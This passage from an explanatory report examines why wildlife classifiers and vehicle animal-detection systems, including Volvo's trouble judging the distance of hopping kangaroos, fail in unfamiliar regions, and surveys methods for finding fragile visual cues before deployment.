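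Change over time is only one cause. Even when the researchers trained on images from every period, ordinary training gave worse results at 214 of the 546 cameras than no training did. When there are few examples of most species, the model can memorise particular photographs, and training can damage features it had already learned.

The recipe deals with these problems in two ways. It limits how much of the model can change, and it corrects for the uneven species counts. The first part is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A network stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Instead of changing a matrix W directly, LoRA keeps it fixed and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

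W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, training adjusts only 16,000 numbers, which leaves less capacity to memorise a few photographs or overwrite what the model learned earlier.

The second part, called balanced softmax, changes the measure of error used in training. If s_c is the model's score for species c, n_c is the number of training images of that species, and y is the right answer, the error is

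−log( n_y e^(s_y) / Σ_c n_c e^(s_c) )

Suppose a camera has 900 images of deer and 100 of boar, and some blurred ones could equally be either. Ordinary training would push the deer score above the boar score by log 9, or 2.20, because nine in ten such blurs are deer. Balanced softmax includes the image counts in the calculation during training, which accounts for the nine-to-one ratio, so the two scores can stay equal. It leaves the counts out when the model is used, so the model gives each species a 50% probability for these blurred images. The model therefore learns what deer and boar look like but not how common they were, which helps when the species mix changes but loses useful information when it stays the same.

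In a test on 20 cameras with training images from all periods, each part alone improved on ordinary training by less than one percentage point, while the two together improved on it by far more. Across all 546 cameras, again with images from all periods, the combination beat the untrained model at 474, while ordinary training did so at 332.

Jeon and colleagues also tried three ways to reduce the remaining loss from changes over time. They raised the scores of species that were missing from recent training images, averaged the trained model with the original, and reused a model from an earlier period that might resemble the next one. Wherever the recipe had fallen below the untrained model, at least one of these methods could recover the loss. However, they chose the best settings by looking at the test results, which a user could not do. When to retrain is also unsolved, since their simple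 rules for deciding did about as well as guessing.

Results from eight cameras with more than a year of images suggest that a short labelling effort can be worse than none. The model scored 76.2% without further training. After training with the recipe on only the first quarter of the periods, it scored 73.1% on the later ones, and after training on the first three-quarters, it scored 82.7%. The comparison is rough because these scores come from different test periods.

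### A British version of DeepFaune

Local training can work much better when the images come from many sites. Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune, the French classifier, on 42,719 cropped images of British animals that several projects had collected over a decade. He replaced its label set with 28 British classes, left most of the network unchanged, and sampled rare classes more often during training. He tested the fine-tuned model on photographs from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project.

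DeepFaune-UK had two versions because a new release of DeepFaune came out with a different backbone. The table gives the share of images, including empty ones, that each model labelled correctly. The last column covers only MammalWeb photo contributors with no known overlap with the training data.

| Model | Exact species | DeepFaune's coarser labels | Coarser labels, no known overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
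| DeepFaune-UK, from DeepFaune 1.4 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK, from DeepFaune 1.5 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune 1.5 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

The first British version beats DeepFaune by 32 points when only the exact species counts as correct, but trails it by 2.6 points when scored with DeepFaune's own labels. Local training therefore added names such as "grey squirrel" and "woodpigeon", with no sign that it made the model better overall at telling apart the animals DeepFaune could already name. DeepFaune's 2.6-point lead could be due to which contributors happened to be in the test (95% interval −0.2 to 4.6 points).

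SpeciesNet does have labels for both squirrels and for the British birds in the test. More often, it lost credit by returning a group that was too broad. For 2,264 images, or 11% of the test, it returned "cervidae family", meaning some kind of deer. The coarser scoring gave no credit for this because DeepFaune distinguishes several deer. If these answers were all correct, which is plausible given how many roe deer SpeciesNet did not label as roe deer, they would account for most of its remaining 15-point deficit.

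Similarly, SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of the African images in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, but 93.6% of those names were right. A broad label such as "mammal" is much better than a wrong answer for someone sorting photographs, but just as useless for a ranger who needs an alert about a rhinoceros.

Adding more labels for local species also allows new kinds of mistakes. The first British version labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, while DeepFaune made that mistake six times. The British version also labelled 30% of the empty images as animals, because its classifier has no "empty" label and assigns an animal label to whatever the detector passes to it. Starting from the newer DeepFaune reduced the fallow deer errors to 126 but did not change the number of mislabelled empty images.

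The worst result for conservation involved red squirrels. The British model had an F1 of 0.99 for both red and grey squirrels on cropped images held out from its own archive. But the MammalWeb test included only three images of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and both versions of the model labelled them as grey. Three images are too few to establish an error rate, but a trap or feeder that acts on the label could harm a protected animal, so its builders would need to test it on local red squirrels first.

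### Test images in the training archive

Fergus had meant the MammalWeb photographs to be independent of the training data. To check, he computed a digital fingerprint of every file; two fingerprints match only if the files are identical. Of the 21,640 test images, 1,039 (4.8%) were also in his archive, and 954 of those were in the part used for training. Most showed pheasants or badgers.

The copies alone could have raised the score by at most 4.8 points, and only if the model would otherwise have got all of them wrong. The copies came from 25 of the 51 known contributors, and other photographs by those 25 may show the same rocks and bushes as the training images. This is a bigger worry, because the model would then have been tested partly on cameras it had trained on.

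Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy, leaving the 20,212 images used for the main scores above. He then repeated the test on 1,850 images from the 26 contributors with no copies in the archive. The British models scored about 90.5% with the coarser labels, no lower than on the main test, and did not differ significantly from DeepFaune. This is reassuring, but the second test is too small to detect a difference of one or two points and includes no red squirrels or muntjac. The fingerprints would also miss a copy that someone had resized or saved again. The check does not cover the data used to train SpeciesNet or the original DeepFaune, so either model could have been trained on some of the test images.

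### How many local images are enough

Fergus also retrained the model on smaller samples of the British crops. It scored 88.7% on the main test with the coarser labels when trained on 10% of the crops (4,270), and 87.9% when trained on all of them. The difference is within the variation between repeated runs. Training on the 10% sample took 22 minutes on one graphics processor.

The 4,270 crops average about 150 per class, far fewer than the 1,000 images per species that Schneider and colleagues recommended. So few were probably enough because DeepFaune could already distinguish European animals and mostly needed training on new labels. An animal missing from its original training data might need many more examples. The result is uncertain for rare species, because only 12 of the 28 classes had more than three test images.

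The small sample was random within each class, so it probably still included many of the sites in the full archive. The experiment therefore shows that a team can do well with a tenth of the images, but it does not show that images from a tenth of the sites would be enough. A team with 4,270 crops from three cameras would be closer to the situation in StreamTrap, where ordinary training hurt performance.

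### Filtering answers by country

Users can also adapt a released model by specifying where their photographs were taken. SpeciesNet's country filter allows this without any local training. The developers deliberately built in this regional cue, and users can change it when they move.

When the filter replaces an excluded species with a broader group, the output file keeps the classifier's five original labels, according to Google's documentation. Users in the United States can also specify a state.

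The filter is less informative than multiplying each score by the local probability of the species, as in the example of the two toads. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph from England a score of 0.5 for kangaroo and 0.4 for hare. Multiplying by how common each animal is in England would make hare the answer. The filter instead replaces kangaroo with a broader group, perhaps "mammal". It also can't correct confusion between two local species, such as roe and fallow deer.

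A filter would help most with mistakes such as those of DeepFaune, which labelled one animal in Britain a raccoon and another a chamois. How much it helps overall is less clear, because Fergus ran SpeciesNet only with the filter on, in both Britain and Africa. Even with the filter on, SpeciesNet labelled some African antelopes "cervidae family", although Kenya, Namibia and Malawi have no native deer and, according to the documentation, the final answer should contain only animals found in the chosen country.

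About 5% of the errors made by DeepFaune-SSA, the classifier for African wildlife, are aardvarks labelled as giant pangolins or elands labelled as bongos, which gives a rough idea of how much a species list could help. A list for Kenya would not prevent all of these mistakes, because bongos live around Mount Kenya, but a list for the Maasai Mara alone could exclude bongos. Even a perfect local list leaves many errors. BioCLIP 2 had a list of the expected species for every camera in StreamTrap and was still unreliable at many of those cameras.

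Some software lets users make a more local list. *speciesnet setup*, the instructions for one such tool, tells users to list the species and groups expected in the project area and recommends starting with whole families. A shorter list removes more wrong answers but is more likely to leave out a species that has just arrived in the area.

If the kangaroo in England had escaped from a zoo, for example, the filter would replace a correct answer with a vaguer one. Grey squirrels and muntjac were introduced to Britain, so a list of native animals would exclude two of the species managers most want to find. Pine martens are native but still recovering, and a county list based on old records could hide their return, though a national list would not.

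The rules therefore need regular updates. In *Taxonomy geofence update*, the developer agentmorris (2025) describes a December 2025 update as the first change to SpeciesNet's geographic rules since its initial release. The update fixed several problems users had reported. Birch and Morris date the open release to March 2025, so those problems could have affected users for about nine months.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on the purpose of the survey. Suppose the classifier gives an excluded species as its top label for 200 of 100,000 photographs, and 195 of those labels are wrong. The filter removes the 195 errors along with five correct labels. That would improve a survey of common deer, but a team watching for an invasive species would lose the photographs it was looking for. The team could keep the filter for routine work and search the original labels for excluded species,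 which in this example would mean checking 200 photographs by hand.

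## Vehicles that met unfamiliar animals

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver-assistance system has a second or two to find an animal, estimate its distance and decide whether to brake. If it gets the distance wrong, the car may brake too late. Software for sorting camera-trap photographs rarely has to estimate distance, and an ecologist who doubts a label can check the photograph. The best-known regional failure on the road is Volvo's trouble with kangaroos. News sites around the world retold the story in 2017, mostly from a single interview, so this section starts with what Volvo's staff said and when.

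### From Swedish moose to Australian kangaroos

Volvo's engineers expected kangaroos to be difficult several years before the story appeared. In an interview before the XC90's launch in late 2014, published as CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, senior safety engineer Martin Magnusson said the first version would concentrate on moose and cows because hitting them causes the worst injuries. He said that adding kangaroos would require data on their shape and behaviour, which Volvo could only collect in Australia. He also expected hopping to be a problem, because pedestrians "keep on the surface", while for kangaroos the image processing would have to account for jumping.

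Magnusson also explained that the car had to recognise particular kinds of animal because Volvo didn't want it to brake for a ball or a flying plastic bag. Reacting only to things it can identify reduces false alarms, but the car may then ignore a local animal that was missing from its training.

Volvo sent a team to film kangaroos at Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, in October 2015 (Autocar Professional, *Volvo Cars begins first ever Australian tests for kangaroo safety research*, 2015). In its announcement, Volvo said that its Swedish research had covered moose, reindeer and cows, and that kangaroos are smaller and more erratic. It cited an estimate of more than 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year on Australian roads.

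The planned system would use a radar in the grille to scan for moving objects and a camera in the windscreen to help determine which way they were moving and whether to act. Volvo put the computer's reaction time at 0.05 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a person. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 32 metres in the time saved.

In June 2016, only eight months after the filming, David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Car Australia, gave sworn evidence to a parliamentary committee on road safety. He did not mention kangaroos, according to the transcript of NSW Parliament's *Inquiry into Driverless Vehicles and Road Safety in New South Wales* (2016). His omission proves little, because the discussion was mostly about urban motorways, where Volvo hoped to have a self-driving car by 2021.

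Pickett described the kangaroo problem a year later, in an interview with ABC News (2017). He said that a kangaroo in mid-hop "actually looks like it's further away", and that it looks closer again when it lands. He added that the car first had to identify the animal, which was hard because a kangaroo's shape differs when it sits, stands or moves. Volvo had first tested its large-animal software on moose in Sweden and was still working on the kangaroo problem. Pickett did not expect this to delay driverless cars in Australia.

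The best-known part of the explanation is that the cars use the ground as a reference point. ABC News reports this without quoting Pickett, though he may well have said it. The article doesn't explain how the system used the ground.

### How a hop could change the apparent distance

A single camera can estimate an animal's distance from the position of its feet in the image. On a flat road, the feet of a nearby animal appear low in the image, and those of a distant one appear closer to the horizon. In *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos*, Gilboy describes Volvo's system as estimating distance this way. Volvo has not published such a method, so the following calculation illustrates the reported mechanism and not the company's software.

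Suppose the camera is at height h above the road and the animal is at distance Z, with its feet at height a. The line of sight from the camera to the feet drops by h − a over the distance Z. The software assumes that the feet are on the road, so it extends the line until it has dropped by the full height h. By similar triangles, this gives

apparent distance = Z × h / (h − a)

With the camera at 1.3 metres and the kangaroo's feet half a metre off the ground, a kangaroo 30 metres away appears to be at 30 × 1.3 / 0.8, or about 49 metres. The error grows quickly with the height of the feet. The kangaroo appears to be 35 metres away when its feet are at 0.2 metres, and 130 metres away when they are at one metre. If its feet are level with the camera or higher, the line from the camera through the feet never meets the road, and the method gives no distance.

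The effect is more troublesome when the car is moving. A half-metre hop takes about 0.32 seconds to reach its highest point and the same time to come down. Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 100 km/h when a kangaroo takes off 30 metres ahead and hops straight across the road:

| Moment | True distance | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 30 m | 30 m |
| Top of the hop | 21 m | 34 m |
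| Landing | 12 m | 12 m |

The kangaroo first seems to move away, although the car is getting closer. It then seems to come 22 metres closer in about a third of a second, a speed of roughly 250 km/h. Software that rejects implausible movements could discard the correct reading when the kangaroo lands, with the car less than half a second away.

Raised ground and camera tilt would cause the same kind of error as hopping. A moose standing on a bank half a metre above the road would also appear to be 49 metres away instead of 30. If braking tipped the camera down by one degree and the software didn't correct for it, an animal standing on the road at 30 metres would appear to be at 50. Even in Sweden, any practical system based on this method would need to guard against errors of this size, for example by tracking the camera's tilt, comparing several frames or checking the distance with radar.

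### What Pickett's account can support

Pickett's remarks are good evidence that Volvo had trouble with kangaroos, but he gave no figures for how many kangaroos the system missed, how large the distance errors were or how often the car braked too late. He was also describing a feature still in development, so his remarks are not evidence that cars already on sale performed worse in Australia than Volvo had promised.

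The radar's role is also unclear. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) describes a camera that matches animal shapes to a database and a radar that measures the distance. The system Volvo announced in 2015 also included a radar. Radar distance measurements do not depend on where the animal's feet are, so a hop should not have changed the measured distance by 19 metres.

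Both accounts could be true if the car had to match each radar echo to an animal in the camera image. If the camera placed a kangaroo at 49 metres and the radar placed it at 30, the software might treat it as two objects and confirm neither. This is speculation, but it shows how a camera error could matter even in a car with radar.

It is also unclear whether the system learned to use the ground to judge distance or whether engineers wrote that rule. If a network learned the rule from walking animals, it could learn a better one from images of hopping animals with measured distances. But if the rule was a fixed formula, more footage would not change its output, and the engineers would have to replace the formula or rely on another sensor.

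In either case, tests on walking moose would not reveal the weakness. However, the ground cue is less closely tied to a region than grass is in the cow example. It works for any animal with its feet on a level road, including a wombat in Australia, and fails for a deer leaping across a road in Sweden. The two countries probably differ mainly in how often the cue fails.

Later reports made the story sound more definite. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* says that Volvo had studied kangaroos at Tidbinbilla for 18 months. ABC News had said only that the team went there 18 months earlier, and Volvo's announcement described research taking place that week. SiliconANGLE (2017) says that almost 90% of Australian road accidents involve kangaroos, but the insurer's figure it cites is nine in ten of about 19,000 collisions with animals.

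### Outlines, and moose that run

The problem Pickett raised about outlines is separate and would remain even if the car measured every distance perfectly. It also more closely resembles the failures of wildlife classifiers. A system that has learned the outline of a moose from the side may not recognise a crouching kangaroo, and learning to recognise a crouching kangaroo may not help it recognise one in mid-hop.

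The owner's manual shows how much Volvo's system depended on outline and movement. According to Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, the system works best when it sees a large animal, such as a moose or horse, directly from the side and moving normally for that animal. The pictured examples are standing still or moving slowly. The manual warns that the system cannot detect:

- large animals that are partly hidden
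- large animals seen from the front or from behind
- large animals that are running or moving fast
- smaller animals, such as cats and dogs

It adds that poor contrast with the background can delay braking or prevent it.

By this description, the system would also miss a moose running across a Swedish road. A failure to detect a fast-moving kangaroo therefore does not show that its unfamiliar shape was the cause. A fair comparison would use moose and kangaroos moving at similar speeds and seen from similar angles, and Volvo has not published one.

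The same weakness could still do more harm in Australia. Suppose a system brakes for 80% of slow animals seen from the side and for 10% of all others. It will brake for 59% of animals overall in a country where 70% of those it meets are slow and seen from the side, but for 31% in a country where only 30% are. As with the impalas and leopards, the overall rate differs only because the mix of animals does.

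Some of the system's detection gaps in its home region were deliberate. Magnusson told CarAdvice that cats and dogs were not a priority because they posed little danger to the people in the car. A collision with a dog in Gothenburg would therefore reflect a decision about what the system should detect, which retraining on images from another region would not address.

### After 2017

Kevin McCann, the managing director of Volvo Australia, expected a solution by 2020, according to SiliconANGLE. No public announcement of a finished kangaroo detector seems to have followed. In June 2024, a newsletter from iMOVE (2024), an Australian transport research organisation, still pointed readers to an ABC article about self-driving cars and their "kangaroo problem".

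Volvo's support pages for Australian drivers don't establish whether its cars can detect kangaroos. *Detection of obstacles with assistance at risk of collision* names elk and horses as examples of large animals and shows them standing or walking slowly. *Detection of surroundings and traffic* names no large species, but warns that an animal's size and speed can prevent the car from identifying it. The examples may come from a manual written for every market, so the absence of kangaroos doesn't prove that the cars can't detect them.

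In August 2026, Volvo Cars announced a Large Animal Alert for its newest electric models. When one car detects a large animal on or near the road, it can warn approaching cars, which could help drivers who have not yet seen the animal. But if every car in the network has the same weakness in detecting kangaroos, sharing alerts won't correct it.

Volvo listed Europe, the United States and Canada as the markets for the new alerts, and did not mention Australia. Its Australian page about the alerts, *New intelligent safety features for Volvo EX60, EX90 and ES90*, gives a moose as the example of a hazard. Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals, cyclists* gives deer and sheep. A large kangaroo can weigh as much as a sheep, so its size alone probably doesn't prevent the newer sensors from detecting it. Only a test with kangaroos could show whether the sensors can recognise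 a kangaroo's outline and follow its hops.

### Self-driving Teslas in Australia

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a more recent test of a system in an unfamiliar country. It steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches and takes over when necessary. The system reached Australia and New Zealand in late 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Full Self Driving Supervised (FSDS) in the Australian Regions*.

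Zuduo Zheng, a transport researcher at the University of Queensland, keeps a public log of his experiences with the system. *First-hand Reports* (Zheng, 2026) describes 64 events from February to April 2026. Only two involved animals, and the car handled both well. It slowed almost to a stop for a puppy running beside the road, and it drove calmly past an Australian white ibis, known locally as a "bin chicken".

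The ibis is a weak test of how a car handles unfamiliar animals, because Florida has a very similar species. The log is also weak evidence about kangaroo detection, since it lists a suburban setting for all but two events. A car could be very bad at detecting kangaroos and still have a clean record if it never encountered one.

*We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) covers more than 100 days of driving on Queensland roads, but none of the problems it describes involves an animal. Zheng and his colleagues recorded over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation, and the car did not complete a single trip without intervention. It had difficulty with a small bridge, railway crossings, complex roundabouts and speed limits that apply only at certain times. In school zones, the researchers had to intervene more than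 90% of the time.

Some of these problems look regional. The car had trouble with Australia's zipper-merge rule, which requires drivers to negotiate who goes first. But the study did not include the same tests in the United States, so it can't show how many of the problems came from the move to Australia. A small bridge with confusing markings could cause problems in any country. Zheng stresses that most of the incidents happened in everyday situations.

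Reports from outside the cities are more favourable but much less detailed. CleanTechnica quotes an owner whose car drove about 700 km from Rockhampton to Townsville with "no real dramas". The article's author owns Tesla shares, and the owners he quotes are mostly enthusiasts. More importantly, nobody recorded how many animals the car passed, so the uneventful trip could mean that the car responded well to several kangaroos or that all of them stayed off the road.

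The public record therefore contains few clear examples of vehicles failing because an animal was unfamiliar. The main one is Volvo's trouble with kangaroos, and the evidence for it is only a description of a problem during development. Volvo's published limits for running moose, cats and dogs concern animals that are common in Sweden. The Tesla reports describe many failures in a new country, but attribute them to roads, signs and traffic.

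This record is not enough to establish that regional failures with animals are rare. A study would need to count collisions, interventions, the animals that the car detected and those that it passed safely. If a car failed to respond to four of five kangaroos in Queensland and 40 of 200 deer in Michigan, a list of incidents would make the deer look like the larger problem, even though the failure rate would be 80% for kangaroos and 20% for deer.

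### What other sensors change

Radar avoids the geometric error by timing how long radio waves take to reach an object and return. For an animal 30 metres away, the round trip takes about 0.2 millionths of a second, whether its feet are on the road or half a metre above it. Lidar does the same with pulses of laser light, and can also record an object's shape in three dimensions by measuring many points. Pickett told the NSW committee in 2016 that Volvo's self-driving trial cars would carry both radar and laser sensors covering every direction.

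Neither sensor identifies the object. Software still has to distinguish a kangaroo from a bush or a plastic bag, and it may have been trained on animals from only one region. If it wrongly classifies an animal as harmless, the car will not brake, even if the sensor measured the distance accurately. Designers could rely less on recognizing the species by making the car brake for any sufficiently large object in its path, but they would then have to deal with the false alarms that Magnusson wanted to avoid.

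Heat is another cue, because a warm animal can stand out at night even when its coat blends into the background. Volvo considered infrared sensors but, according to Magnusson, rejected them because of their cost and because heavy rain makes them less accurate. Cost may matter less for roadside equipment, since one installation can serve every passing driver.

A trial of an animal warning system was starting in August 2026 on the Monaro Highway, south of Canberra. *Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway* (Vázquez, 2026) describes how the system monitors a 300-metre stretch with heat-sensing and optical cameras. When its software detects a kangaroo, deer, wombat or other animal nearby, a roadside sign lights up.

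Warning drivers that an animal is near is easier than braking automatically. For the sign, an error of 19 metres matters much less, and confusing a kangaroo with a deer would not matter. The developers can also tune the software to the local animals and scenery. But the cameras are fixed, like camera traps, so the trial would need a second site to show whether the system works elsewhere.

### When the size of a car is the regional cue

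Car detection provides a clearer measured example of a regional cue that causes errors with more than one type of sensor. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied systems that use lidar or pairs of cameras to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars. Accuracy fell drastically when they trained a system on data from one place and tested it on data from another, mainly because the average size of cars differs between regions. A simple correction for average size removed much of the loss.

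An invented example shows why size matters so much. Suppose a typical car is 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high in the training region, and 4.8 by 2.0 by 1.7 in the new one. A model finds a car in the new region and centres its box perfectly, but gives the box the size it learned at home. Tests of this kind usually divide the volume that the two boxes share by the total volume they cover. Here the smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, so the score is

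(3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5) / (4.8 × 2.0 × 1.7) = 9.36 / 16.32 = 0.57

A common standard for cars requires an overlap of at least 0.7, so this detection would count as a failure even though the model found the car and put the box in the right place. Part of a fall in accuracy can therefore come from how strict the test is. The error could still matter on the road, because the box would end 45 centimetres short of the car's bumper.

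The remedy requires only the average size of cars in the new region, which a developer can look up without collecting labelled images. The developer can then adjust the model's boxes or resize the cars in its training data to match. Developers can correct a wildlife classifier in a similar way, using a table of local species.

Kangaroos are harder to correct for in this way. Suppose a camera system estimates distance from an animal's apparent height and assumes that every large animal is 1.8 metres tall. A kangaroo 30 metres away that is 1.2 metres tall when crouching would appear to be 45 metres away. If it stood up to 1.6 metres, it would appear to be 34 metres away. Assuming an average height of 1.4 metres instead would give estimates of 35 and 26 metres, which are better, but the kangaroo would still seem to move nine metres when it had only stood up.

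Radar or lidar would remove that distance error, but the software would still have to recognise both postures as the same animal. An average height does not describe either outline, so the developer would need images of kangaroos crouching, standing and hopping, or a way to detect obstacles without recognising them.

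## Finding fragile cues before any images of the new region exist

Volvo's Martin Magnusson expected hopping to cause problems about a year before the company sent a team to film kangaroos. He knew how the software judged moving objects and that kangaroos jump. A developer in his position has no photographs from the new region, but does have the model, its training data and general knowledge of the place.

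Images from the home region can help the developer find out which cues the model uses. The developer can then consider whether each cue is likely to hold in the new region, which the home images alone can't show.

### Leaving out one region at a time

If the training images come from several regions, the developer can treat each region in turn as if it were the unknown one. This is called leave-one-region-out testing:

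1. Set aside every image from one region.
2. Train a new model on the other regions, and make all other choices, such as when to stop training, without using the region set aside.
3. Test the model on that region and record the score.
4. Repeat the process until every region has had its turn.

The second rule is easy to break by accident. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) describes a strict version for satellite data, which leaves out one county at a time. Even the numbers used to rescale the inputs come only from the training counties. The paper also includes a harder test that uses continents as the regions.

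The scores in this table are invented. Each one comes from a model trained on the other three regions.

| Region left out | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conifer forest | 94% | 86% |
| Farmland | 92% | 85% |
| Coast | 91% | 84% |
| Dry hills | 59% | 81% |
| Mean | 84% | 84% |
| Gap between best and worst | 35 points | 5 points |

The two models have the same mean accuracy, but in a place like the dry hills, model A would mislabel about two images in five and model B about one in five. The large gap also suggests that model A depends on something the dry hills lack, so the developer has a reason to look for it. Model B's 81% accuracy shows that the images from the dry hills are not simply too hard.

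A region with few images can also score low by chance. *Geographical Context Matters* (2025), which tests land-cover maps by leaving out each of eight natural regions in turn, gives this warning about two of them. If the dry hills had only 40 independent images, the 59% score could easily be wrong by 15 points in either direction. The uncertainty would usually be larger if some of the images came from the same camera, because those images are not independent.

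The destination can score below even the worst of the four regions. If someone picked all five at random from the same pool, the destination would have roughly a one in five chance of scoring lowest. With 19 regions instead of four, the chance would be one in 20.

This calculation fails if the destination differs from every training region in the same way. A moose detector could score 95% in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Canada without being tested on any animal that hops, such as a kangaroo. The training images may also all come from the same season. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) reports that a crop model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 40.2% with distance from its American training data. Its accuracy also collapsed on images from the wrong season, while its average confidence stayed high. Testing on left-out regions would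 not have revealed the seasonal weakness if all the images came from summer.

### Sorting errors by scene

Leaving out regions shows that a model is fragile, but not which cue is responsible. A developer can look for the cue by sorting the model's mistakes by scene. In the deer and ibex example, the developer can sort the background model's results by species and ground, without any images from elsewhere, and see that it labels every deer on grass correctly and every deer on rock wrongly.

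Sorting usually requires someone to label the scenes. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need these labels. The researchers alter every training image in the same fixed way and record whether the trained model changes its answer. These records help identify the images where the shortcut doesn't work, which then get more weight in a second round of training.

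Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. The method raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true background labels raised it to 85.8%, so the method achieved most of that gain.

A detector's errors need to be sorted more finely, because it may miss an animal due to where the animal stands or what is in front of it. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose such explanations and then checks them statistically against the detector's errors.

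Sorting errors only works if the home images contain some conflicts. If every deer stood on grass, the background model would make no mistakes to sort. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) instead searches the training images for suspicious associations. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break CLIP's internal activity down into recognisable features, such as "beach" or "turtle shell".

For each feature, one test hides the matching part of the image and measures how far CLIP's confidence in the right label falls. A second test shows only that part and measures how much confidence remains. A feature that matters little in these tests but appears unusually often with one class is a suspected fragile cue. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of leatherback turtle photographs show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

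Choi and Lim checked the method on NICO++, a dataset in which each class had a known misleading context. When they retrieved the ten images that most strongly showed a suspected cue, 73–74% contained the right cue, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. On Waterbirds, their method and two earlier ones all scored 100%, so that test is too easy to show which is better.

The tool finds associations in the data, but a given classifier may not use them. Choi and Lim also sorted ImageNet test images by whether the object's features and its usual context were strong or weak. Across 34 models, accuracy was higher for clear objects in unusual contexts than for unclear objects in their usual contexts. This fits the theoretical result that strong cues from the animal can make a misleading background harmless.

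### Testing whether a model relies on a feature

Researchers can test whether a classifier uses a feature by suppressing it inside the network and seeing whether the answer changes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example with a tropical kingbird, which has a yellow chest. When the researchers suppressed a feature for yellow feathers, the classifier's answer changed to gray kingbird, a similar species with a gray chest.

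Relying on a feature is not a fault in itself, since yellow feathers, for example, are a good cue for a tropical kingbird. To predict whether a cue will fail, the developer has to combine the result of suppressing it with knowledge of the new region. If suppressing "spots" stops a classifier from recognising leopards, the developer can predict trouble in Malaysia without any local photographs, because nearly all leopards there are black.

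Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for fragile cues in models that answer questions about images. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A detector then ranked photographs by how clearly each cue appeared. The researchers compared the model's answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs and kept the cue for which the answers differed most.

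The table shows three of the five models tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A false sighting means the model reported an object that wasn't there.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | False sightings, cue present | False sightings, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
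| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

A bird feeder was the cue most likely to make LLaVA report a bird that wasn't there. An ecologist who used such a model to count visits to a feeder could therefore record birds that never came. Telling the models about the misleading cues did not reliably help.

The method probably overstates the gaps somewhat because it keeps the largest of many differences. With 100 photographs at each end and accuracy near 90%, the largest of 32 differences could reach eight or nine points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with random rankings and found evidence of a real effect, but the photographs differ in more than the named cue. The models tested are also small or older, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

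### Editing one attribute at a time

Editing an image allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can change one cue while the animal and the rest of the scene stay the same. They can swap the background, for example, and image generators now also let them change colour, weather or position.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, tested 13 models that trace the outlines of objects. They also regenerated each photograph without changing its content, to measure any damage from the editing itself. The scores, averaged over the models, run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones.

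| Edit | Pascal photographs | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerated without a change | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Object's colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Object's material | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style, such as a painting | 76.2 | 35.6 |

Regeneration alone lowered scores by about one point, so the edits themselves caused most of the other losses. Yin and colleagues conclude that, of these edits, material changes do the most harm. That is true of the Pascal photographs, but weather and style changes did more harm on COCO.

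The size of a drop in score doesn't show how much it matters for a move to a new region, because some edits, such as making sheep wooden, match no region, while others, such as changing coats or weather, reflect real differences between regions. In separate tests on the Pascal photographs, shrinking or moving objects lowered scores by at most 3.3 points on average. Those tests moved objects within everyday scenes and didn't test distance estimates, so they don't show that a car could handle a hopping animal.

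A stress test should record the model's score as well as its answer. In the deer example, when the animal has the shape and horns of a deer, replacing grass with rock lowers the probability of "deer" from 99% to 64%. The answer is still "deer", so a test that counts only changed answers would miss the model's reliance on grass.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) found the same problem in a real network. The images showed cats and dogs with eight kinds of artificial cue added, such as a coloured border. Changing one cue rarely changed the network's answer, because the others still supported the same answer. A test based on changed answers found none of the cues in three of five runs, while a test based on changed scores found all eight.

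Alavi's method starts from the model's mistakes, comparing captions of difficult images with captions of images the model handles confidently. It treats the differences as suspect cues and tests them by editing images. Further training on the edited images reduces the model's reliance on the confirmed cues.

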